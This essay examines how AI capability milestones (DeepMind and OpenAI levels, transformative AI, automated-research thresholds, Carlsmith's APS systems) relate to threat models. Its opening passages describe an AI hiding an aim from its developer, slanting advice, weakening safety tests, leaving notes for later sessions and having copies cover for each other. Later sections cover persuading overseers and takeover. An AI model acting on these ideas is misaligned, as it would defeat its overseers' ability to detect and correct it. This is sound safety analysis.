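Even a chatbot might manage a crude version of this. Suppose training has left it with a preference for lax testing, and a team asks for its advice every day for a month. It could slant every answer the same way without remembering the earlier ones, because each conversation would begin with the same preference. It would need to be able to slant advice without anyone noticing, and fluent conversation is a poor measure of that ability.

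A reasoner seems better equipped for concealment, since predicting what a reviewer will catch is a kind of problem-solving. Level 2 is also the easiest level to check. Two judges could agree on a set of problems, give them to the AI and to people with doctorates, and compare the scores. But a good score on basic problems would not show that a system could conceal anything, and a system with a jagged profile might be much better at one than the other.

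Level 3 could be too low for this threat or higher than necessary, although it seems the closest match because it involves acting over time. It could be too low because an agent that can act for several days may not be able to keep its aim hidden for several weeks. If an agent had an 80% chance of keeping its aim hidden in any given week, and each week were independent of the others, its chance of lasting four weeks would be about 41% (0.8^4). Level 3 could be higher than necessary because an agent that could work for only an hour at a time might keep going for months by leaving notes for its next session in files that nobody read closely.

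In the fuller description of Level 3, the agent also acts on a user's behalf, whereas an agent with a hidden aim only appears to do so. Axios pointed out that neither OpenAI's five levels nor Google DeepMind's refer to AI that initiates action without human direction. Google DeepMind's separate autonomy scale doesn't cover such AI either, because it concerns work that people choose to hand over.

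Level 4, AI that can aid invention, is mostly irrelevant to whether a system could hide an aim from its developer. AlphaFold aids invention but has no means of hiding an aim from anyone. Inventiveness would matter if the developer's monitoring were so good that an AI could evade it only by inventing a new method.

At Level 5, whether an AI could keep a secret for several weeks depends on the organisation whose work it can do. An AI that could do all the work of an intelligence agency presumably could, but one that could do the work of a grocery store might not be able to. If the system consisted of many copies, they could divide up the sabotage and cover for one another, but every message between them would give a monitor a chance to detect it.

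None of the five levels includes a budget or a limit on the number of attempts. The levels are more useful for early observation, because people can watch a system work as an agent for several days before trusting it with anything important. This would show them that it can do the work, but not whether it is also good at pursuing a hidden aim.

OpenAI has used a different kind of definition for its own safeguards. *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, explains that Astra needed stronger protections because it had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. A comparable threshold for the hidden aim might be that a system can pursue an undisclosed goal through a month of separate tasks, while expert reviewers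 check its output, and go undetected in at least half of such trials. A chatbot, a reasoner or an agent could meet that description.

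## Can a milestone defined by its effects on the world serve as a prerequisite?

Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's levels grade AI systems by what they can do, whereas the term *transformative AI* classifies them by their effects on the world. Holden Karnofsky defined the term in 2016 for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that planned to make the risks of advanced AI a priority that year.

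### From a historical comparison to a growth rate

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a short definition and a longer one. In the short one, AI counts as transformative if the change it brings about is "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he added three descriptions and counted AI as transformative if it fitted any of them:

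- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over 50% of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI technology advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition itself.

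The description based on jobs and wages is a capability level, since an AI could meet it without being employed. The other two depend partly on what happens afterwards.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, quantified the idea in a draft report on when such AI might arrive. She defined such AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", in a passage that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo quotes in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). The factor of ten comes from the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from about 0.1% a year to about 1%. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* restates the threshold for today's economy as growth of about 20–30% a year. An economy growing at 25% a year doubles in about three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

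Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software everywhere they could profit from it, so software could qualify before it had changed anything.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) found the existing definitions of transformative AI ambiguous and proposed three grades of it. All three require the potential for "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources.

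- *Narrowly transformative AI* could bring such change to one area of society, as nuclear weapons did to warfare.
- *Transformative AI* could bring it to most important aspects of life, as electricity did.
- *Radically transformative AI* could also shift the usual measures of human progress and well-being as drastically as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

An AI as important as electricity would thus be transformative by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition but not by Karnofsky's, which is much more demanding. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter Karnofsky's definition imagine something much too small. Cotra's standard also far exceeds anything on record. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, trend growth per person in the world's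 leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even with steam engines, electricity and the internet.

| Definition | Number | Can AI qualify before it has any effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, short | None | No |
| Karnofsky, jobs and wages | Most full-time jobs, or over 50% of world wages | Yes |
| Cotra | Tenfold faster growth, now about 20–30% a year | Yes, if it would have the effect once used wherever profitable |
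| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, all grades | None | Yes, if it has the potential |

### Why forecasters chose it

Karnofsky wanted to know which developments could matter most, and he could answer that without guessing what the AI would look like. His definition specifies how large the AI's effects must be, but leaves open whether the system has emotions, resembles a human mind or can do most of what people can. He meant it to be less restrictive than AGI or superintelligence. An AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it did everything else badly.

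Many narrow systems acting together could also meet the definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has caused a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and they think such changes came from clusters of technologies. AI could produce a similar cluster, with separate systems for language, vision and robotics that together do most of the world's work. A forecaster who waited for one system that could do everything would miss such a change.

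The same openness is a drawback for a threat model. A surveillance network and an automated laboratory could both be transformative and share almost no abilities. Someone who learns that a threat requires transformative AI still doesn't know which ability to test for.

### One model, held back and then released

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January. Until September only its own staff use the model, inside the company's network. Then the company puts it on sale, and two years later hospitals, banks and electricity suppliers depend on it. The company never retrains the model or changes its tools.

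This model meets the same capability levels on all three dates, but its actual impact is close to nothing in January and may be enormous two years after its release. Whether capability or impact matters depends on the threat.

| Threat | What it needs besides capability | Dated by capability | Dated by economic impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model weakens its developer's safety tests | Internal use | About right | Too late |
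| Thieves copy the model and use it for cyberattacks | A hole in the company's security | About right | Too late |
| A customer uses the model to plan an attack | An account | Months too early | Too late |
| A shared fault disables hospitals and power suppliers at once | Wide reliance on one model | Years too early | Closer, if the measure covers those sectors |
| Governments cannot restrict AI because too many people profit from it | Large profits across the economy | Years too early | About right |

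"About right" means only that the threat becomes possible around then. Whether it happens also depends on the model's tendencies and the people guarding it. Anyone who treated economic impact as a prerequisite for the threats in the first two rows would have ruled them out from January to September, when both were possible. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from an internal prototype, so economic impact could not have served as a warning.

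Cotra's condition partly avoids this problem. If the model would speed up growth tenfold once everyone who could profit from it was using it, it qualifies in January. But this potential effect is harder to verify than an actual one, because January's growth figures can't confirm it. Someone has to estimate how the economy would respond to a product that nobody can buy yet, and two well-informed economists could easily disagree.

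### How far use lags behind ability

An AI ability could arrive years before its economic effect. Scott Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will last less than three years and a 50% chance that it will last less than ten.

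The delay occurs because companies have to adapt the AI to particular jobs, and regulators may have to approve it. Kokotajlo adds that faster growth might require new products, robots and factories, and that newcomers would have to compete with established firms that have already paid for theirs. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that technologies such as electricity often raise productivity only after many complementary inventions.

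Recent surveys show that AI uptake has been uneven. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the figure has since reached 25.0%, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. Gallup found that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

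AI use was much more common among the 1,719 people who answered McKinsey's survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89% worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Yet only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. The effect on jobs was smaller still. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites a Census Bureau supplement covering November 2025 to February 2026, in which 95.7% of businesses reported that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months.

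In the same year, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. An analyst who judged AI's abilities by its effect on payrolls would have had little reason to expect either.

Delay explains only part of the gap. The best result on the Remote Labor Index is 41.3%, so some businesses may be holding back because AI can't yet do what they need. Cost is also a factor, as about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had constrained their use of AI. We can't tell from the surveys whether a business has been slow to adopt a capable system or has tried it and found that it didn't work well enough.

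The figures also depend on whom surveyors ask and what they ask. Tabarrok notes that when the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 from producing goods and services to any business function, the reported share rose from about 10% to about 18%. At about the same time, roughly 41% of individuals in a different survey said they used generative AI for work (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). A threshold of one-third adoption, for example, would have been met according to the survey of individuals but not according to the Census Bureau's.

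Economic measures can also move before AI has the capabilities they are meant to indicate. Lichtenberg reports Goldman Sachs's estimate that AI hardware investment in the United States is running $697 billion, or 2.1% of GDP, above its 2022 level. The bank also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, compared with 208,000 announced layoffs that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023. This spending reflects what investors expect AI to do, so it would raise GDP for a while even if the models disappointed.

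### Growth and the point of no return

Kokotajlo's case against GDP starts from the observation that faster growth and a loss of human control would both be effects of AI's abilities, but each would require a different set of abilities and follow them after a different delay. Suppose that in year 1 AI gains the abilities needed to speed up economic growth, but investment and regulation delay the effect by six years. In year 4 it gains the abilities needed to seize political power, and it takes one year to use them. Humans lose control in year 5 and growth speeds up in year 7, even though the abilities needed for growth came first.

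He gives several reasons to take that order seriously. Automating much of the economy requires AI that is cheaper than workers, but a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to guide a political faction. A government might also keep its best AI for itself, so that little of it reached the market. And a misaligned AI might at first need only to persuade the people in charge that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid, rather than conquer anything.

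Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't accelerate much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy, which shows only that domination can precede growth. He also accepts that AI might speed up growth years before anyone loses control. He claims that faster growth and loss of control are too loosely connected for one to stand in for the other.

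One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra economic growth should come before any catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that a noticeable acceleration in growth might require automating about 30% of human tasks, by which time AI might also have the skills for at least one kind of takeover. The 30% is a guess, and the reply doesn't rule out smaller economic signs. He agrees that the market value of the leading AI projects would be a considerably better indicator than GDP, presumably because investors can respond to an ability before the wider economy does.

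Instead of growth, he proposes that forecasters try to date the *point of no return*, the day on which people lose most of their power to reduce the risks of AI. *The date of AI Takeover* describes how this could happen while a superhuman AI is still confined to a laboratory. In his scenario, nobody knows how to align the AI, competitors are about to build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The takeover might still be years away, but nobody could prevent it.

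The point of no return is a better target than transformative AI for planning safety work, because research that arrives after it is useless, but it is no better as a prerequisite. Like transformative AI, it is defined by an effect, the loss of human influence, and leaves open which abilities would cause that effect. People might recognise it only in hindsight, if at all. Kokotajlo allows that influence might be lost gradually over several years, perhaps starting years ago, in which case any single date would be somewhat arbitrary. The idea does give a threat model a deadline, since each necessary ability has to be detected while people can still respond to it.

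### When catastrophe counts as transformation

Even a perfectly timed impact milestone can fail as a prerequisite if the harm itself meets the milestone's definition. *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* defines transformative AI as AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". Suppose an AI that is good at biology and little else designs a virus that kills most of humanity. That AI would meet the definition, so the claim that such a catastrophe requires transformative AI is true by definition. The claim would hold even if the AI were a minor improvement on existing software, so it can't help anyone decide whether today's systems are capable enough.

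Adding "potential" to the definition, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do, doesn't help. An AI that could kill most of humanity has the potential to drastically change the measures of human well-being, so it would count as radically transformative for that reason alone.

Cotra's definition avoids the circularity because it requires the economy to grow ten times faster, which a pandemic doesn't cause. The claim that catastrophe requires transformative AI is then a prediction that may well be false. Nuclear weapons could kill a large part of humanity but have never produced growth of 20% a year. An AI might likewise be able to cause enormous destruction without being able to run a factory.

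The circularity is harmless in Karnofsky's original use of the term, because a funder choosing what to work on can reasonably group together everything that might change the world that much, including disasters. It becomes a problem when someone uses the term to describe what AI must be able to do rather than what is at stake. Karnofsky's own later work shows how to avoid this. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his summary of Cotra's report, he first describes transformative AI by the "qualitatively different future" it would bring, then concentrates on AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology. People could test for that ability before the future arrived.

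### Threats that need wide use

Some threats do depend on what AI has already done to the world. In one of Kokotajlo's examples of a point of no return, weak, narrow systems are embedded throughout the economy. They make so much money that politicians won't slow their development or keep them out of positions of power, even though safety research is falling behind. No single system needs remarkable abilities. The prerequisite is that many people depend on AI for their income, which a laboratory test of one model could not reveal.

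The same goes for a fault that disables many power suppliers at once. The model must be able to run a power station, but there is no danger of a national blackout until enough suppliers have handed control to it. An impact measure can even give early warning here, because regulators can count those suppliers before anything goes wrong.

The measure still has to match the threat. World economic growth and national AI adoption would both be poor guides to the safety of a country's electricity. Lichtenberg reports that more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, compared with 25% of all businesses, so a threat that spreads through software companies could be well advanced while the national average was modest.

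Using AI also doesn't imply depending on it. An employee who asks a chatbot to edit an email a few times a year counts towards Gallup's 53%, and a company can report regular use of AI even if it could stop using it immediately. For the blackout, a regulator would learn more by asking each supplier how long it could keep the power on without the model.

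## What counts as AI that automates AI research?

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones, so AI can change AI research long before it changes hospitals or power stations. Some forecasters and safety policies therefore define levels by how much AI research AI can do, or by how much faster AI makes it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has a series of such levels. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent.

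### From Automated Coder to superintelligence

| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would prefer AI researchers working alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
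| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines AC and TED-AI, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines SAR. The ASI definition comes from the same group's forecasting model.

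Whether an AI counts as AC or SAR depends on what a company would be willing to give up. For example, a company with 500 software engineers and plenty of AI has an Automated Coder if it would rather dismiss every engineer and leave all the coding to AI than keep the engineers and have them work without AI.

No company has to make this choice, but considering it shows why the share of code that AI writes is a poor substitute for this test. Suppose AI writes 95% of the company's code, but only people can trace the faults that crash a large training run. The company might well keep its engineers, because training would stop without them. An AC also doesn't have to be better than the engineers at everything, because it could make up for clumsy work by being cheap, fast and able to try again.

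For SAR, the job is research, which includes deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill forecasters call "research taste". The AI is also compared with a much stronger group of humans, the world's best researchers instead of the company's own staff. And it has to manage without human colleagues, whereas a company that replaced its engineers with an AC would still have human researchers to decide what the AC should build.

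A company that would prefer to do without people could still employ all of its researchers to check its SAR's work, so reaching this level doesn't mean that human oversight has ended.

TED-AI and ASI involve no such choice. They compare AI with people across virtually all cognitive tasks, but they share a weakness with the Levels of AGI because nobody has specified those tasks. They are also much broader than SAR. A SAR might be very bad at persuasion or biology, so an analyst whose threat model needs either ability can't infer it from skill at AI research. The forecasters expect automated researchers to produce the broader systems soon, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

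### Two calculations with uplift

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work. With an uplift of 2, people finish in one day what used to take them two.

A large uplift on most of a job can produce a much smaller uplift on the whole. Suppose AI speeds up 90% of an engineer's work 30-fold and doesn't help with the other 10%. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes three hours for the part that AI speeds up and ten for the rest, so the whole job goes about 7.7 times as fast. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the job would go only ten times as fast. If AI could instead speed up 99% of the work 30-fold, the overall uplift would be about 23-fold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same effect in the company's own research, where the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of people's effort.

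The other calculation estimates when AC will arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to forecast this from coding uplift rather than time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an AC would need. Their simplest model, from August, assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference.

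Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings (log<sub>2</sub> 19), or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

The estimated arrival date of AC depends less on the uplift that AC requires than on the other inputs. The required uplift is 32 in the median case of the group's full model, which would delay AC by less than four months. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring AC forward by six months. If the true uplift in August was only 1.2, the upper end of the range in a METR study of software developers, AC would arrive almost a year later.

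The forecasters also considered other evidence, and their median dates for AC were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Three months later, events had made both the calculation and these dates outdated. In the November update, every author expected SAR, a higher level than AC, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed AI development.

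### Faster coding, faster research and faster progress

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this implies for research, though this is his personal opinion and some of his colleagues dispute it.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps them with nothing else. Under a standard economic formula, their total output then rises with the square root of their code output, so 8 times as much code means each researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done. AI probably helps less with high-stakes code than with low-stakes code, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. If AI also uses more lines of code to do the same thing, the true figure could be close to 2.

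Faster researchers still need computers to run their experiments, so research speeds up less than their labour does. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the research speed-up equals the labour uplift raised to the power 0.55. By this rule, a labour uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

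In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra, now at METR, reasons in the opposite direction and gets a much larger number. She starts with AI capabilities improving twice as fast as before. Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods, so if only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, the labour uplift has to be the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so sustaining the new pace for several months might take an uplift of about 10.

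Kwa and Cotra disagree almost threefold about the labour uplift that corresponds to a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra's calculation treats training compute as a separate input and allows for discoveries becoming harder, while Kwa's rule of thumb does neither. Neither author has measured the exponents. A company could therefore describe the same situation by reporting that AI makes its researchers ten times faster or that AI has doubled its rate of progress.

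### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at tasks that its researchers give them. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results from the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026):

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
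| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These are estimated rates of success without human help, and they varied greatly with the type of work. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

The rates are for work that researchers chose to hand over, which may be easier for AI than the work they kept. For its earlier figures, published in September, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. The results are therefore much better evidence about coding and technical support than about research taste, which a SAR would need.

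OpenAI also sets itself goals that sound like levels. In September it announced reaching one of them, an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern need not be an AC, since a company could rely on it every day and still be unwilling to give up its engineers. The automated researcher need not be a SAR, because OpenAI intends it to work under human supervision and hasn't said that it must outperform the world's best researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI currently considers people central to AI development.

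### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the pace of progress instead of individual tasks. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

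The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimates that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The real uncertainty is wider than that interval. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR's possible explanations for the drop include that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work.

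Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the acceleration because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues adopted in November.

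METR's report surprised the forecasters. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR estimated. The report became the biggest single reason for their new forecasts, which include a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Their methods give different dates for SAR: extrapolating from staff-reported uplift gives mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would undermine the main conclusions. A larger concern is that the forecasts depend heavily on one estimate for one company.

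### The thresholds in company safety policies

A company whose research suddenly speeds up may develop dangerous capabilities before it has protections against them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written thresholds for this risk. The wording can change quickly. Anthropic put three versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* into effect between late April and early July 2026, and Cotra summarises the threshold in the latest, version 3.4 (2026). The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries below come from their 2025 frameworks, which later revisions may have changed.

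| Policy | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
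| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | AI makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

Google DeepMind's automation threshold is the closest to SAR, but the AI has to match Google's teams rather than beat the world's best researchers. It is also the only one of the five that mentions cost.

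The thresholds based on speed are impact-defined milestones, like transformative AI, except that the impact is on a single company. That impact depends on the company's staff and computers as well as its models. Thieves who copied a model from Anthropic would get the model's hacking skills, but without comparable computing power they wouldn't get the same acceleration.

A company can also pass such a threshold even if no particular model has. In a filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think this model had met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model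 and the other is about the company's research.

Even a numerical threshold left room for disagreement about when it was crossed. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. A private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a true figure above 2 as plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

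Anthropic counts expected progress, so it can act before the acceleration shows up in its data, but it has to rely on its own forecast. OpenAI's speed criterion is less prone to false alarms but much slower to trigger. At five times the 2024 pace, a company that waited four months to confirm the speedup would have made as much progress as 20 months would have brought at the 2024 pace. OpenAI's alternative criterion, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning if people could agree on how to recognise such a scientist.

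### Should threat models be built around it?

Automated research is a candidate for the main reference point because it is a cause in many threat models. If AI makes research much faster, new abilities may arrive in quick succession, leaving people less time to test and prepare for each one. The systems doing the research would also have access to training runs and safety tests, which a misaligned AI would need to influence its successors. A company can look for this speedup internally, before it sells the model or the wider economy responds.

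In practice, outsiders see little of what the company sees. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible precaution, since publishing the information might worsen the problem METR was studying, but it prevents other experts from checking the most important step in the argument.

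Much of the remaining evidence is self-reported by staff. Cotra cites informal reports of a roughly 12-fold uplift at Anthropic, and finds it encouraging that they agree with her own estimate. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In one METR experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The wording of the question also matters. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), people reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

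Controlled studies have the opposite problem. METR (2026) thinks its later study of developers probably understated uplift, because it missed some of the most enthusiastic AI users and the tasks on which people expected AI to help most. Lifland and colleagues argued in August that the surveys can show a trend even if staff exaggerate, as long as they don't exaggerate more each time. That is a reasonable defence of the estimated doubling time, but not of the starting value.

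Many threats don't require automated research at all, which is a more basic objection than secrecy or bad surveys, since those might be fixable. The Hugging Face attack took skill at hacking and coordination, and an AI that designed a deadly virus could be useless at machine learning. Even sabotage inside an AI company might need much less than an AC, since agents that already monitor training runs could fail to report a fault. An analyst who waited for AC before considering these threats could be far too late.

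Automated research is therefore a good reference point for how much time people will have to respond, but not for whether a given system is dangerous. If a threat depends on faster research, the threat model should specify which kind of speed matters. If the danger is that safety research can't keep up with new capabilities, Anthropic's doubling of progress is close to the right measure. If the danger is that people stop reading the code that AI writes, an eightfold increase in code could be enough, even if progress has barely sped up.

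## Can levels be defined by what a particular threat requires?

An analyst can write the threat model first, list the abilities each step uses, and define the level as having those abilities, rather than choosing a general level and asking which threats it allows.

### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for a single threat, in which AI systems seek power over people and eventually disempower humanity for good. Joseph Carlsmith, who was then at Open Philanthropy, focused on systems with three properties:

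- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using an internal picture of how the world works.
- *Strategic awareness*: that picture is accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

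He calls a system with all three an APS system, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

Carlsmith argues that power is useful for almost any objective. A system will usually do better at a task with more computing power, and worse if someone switches it off. Planning and strategic awareness make this relevant to how a system behaves. A program that only predicts protein shapes has no plans that power could help with. In Carlsmith's view, AlphaGo does plan, but it models only the Go board, so it can't consider what would happen if someone turned it off. Advanced capability makes power-seeking worth worrying about, because people could easily stop a power-seeking system that was bad at everything.

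To meet Carlsmith's definition, a system must know about power and use that knowledge in its own plans. His rough guide to strategic awareness is whether the system could say what would happen if it had more computing power, about as well as a person could. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning in his sense unless it produces the plan to advance an objective of its own. A written exam about power would therefore test whether a system has the knowledge, but not whether it uses it in its own plans.

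Carlsmith avoids the term "AGI" mainly because he thinks AI could disempower people without being AGI. He also finds the term muddled, because some people use it for human-level AI and others for a humanlike ability to learn, and because the usual contrast with "narrow AI" confuses learning tasks with performing them. He rejects "transformative AI" because a takeover would itself be a transformation, so the transformation would be "the result, not the cause".

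The first of the six premises in his argument is that it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070. In 2021 he gave this a 65% chance, but he gave an existential catastrophe of this kind by then only about a 5% chance. He raised the second estimate to over 10% a year later. The estimates differ because of the other premises, which include that people will have strong incentives to build these systems and that safe ones will be much harder to build.

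He was aiming for a necessary condition more than a sufficient one, and doubts that any capability threshold is both. His definition works well for jagged profiles, because the system has to excel only at *some* set of powerful tasks. For the same reason, a tester can't use it to determine which tasks to check. It also doesn't apply to every other threat. The research agent that weakens safety tests has to get past its reviewers, which it might do without outperforming the best humans at anything.

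### Types of AI named after threats

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give separate names to several strategically relevant types of AI. They include:

- *Pandemic AI*, which can design and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic.
- *Cyberwarfare AI*, which can plan and carry out sophisticated cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure.
- *Self-sustaining AI*, which can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence.
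- *Recursive AI*, which can do all the work of AI research and development without people, and so create much more advanced AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues stress that these types may arrive before or after AGI. They define AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, including abilities such as recognising speech and keeping a musical beat. AGI in this sense is not necessary for cyberwarfare AI, because a system could shut down a power grid without being able to keep a beat. It is also not sufficient, because most well-educated adults don't know how to shut down a power grid.

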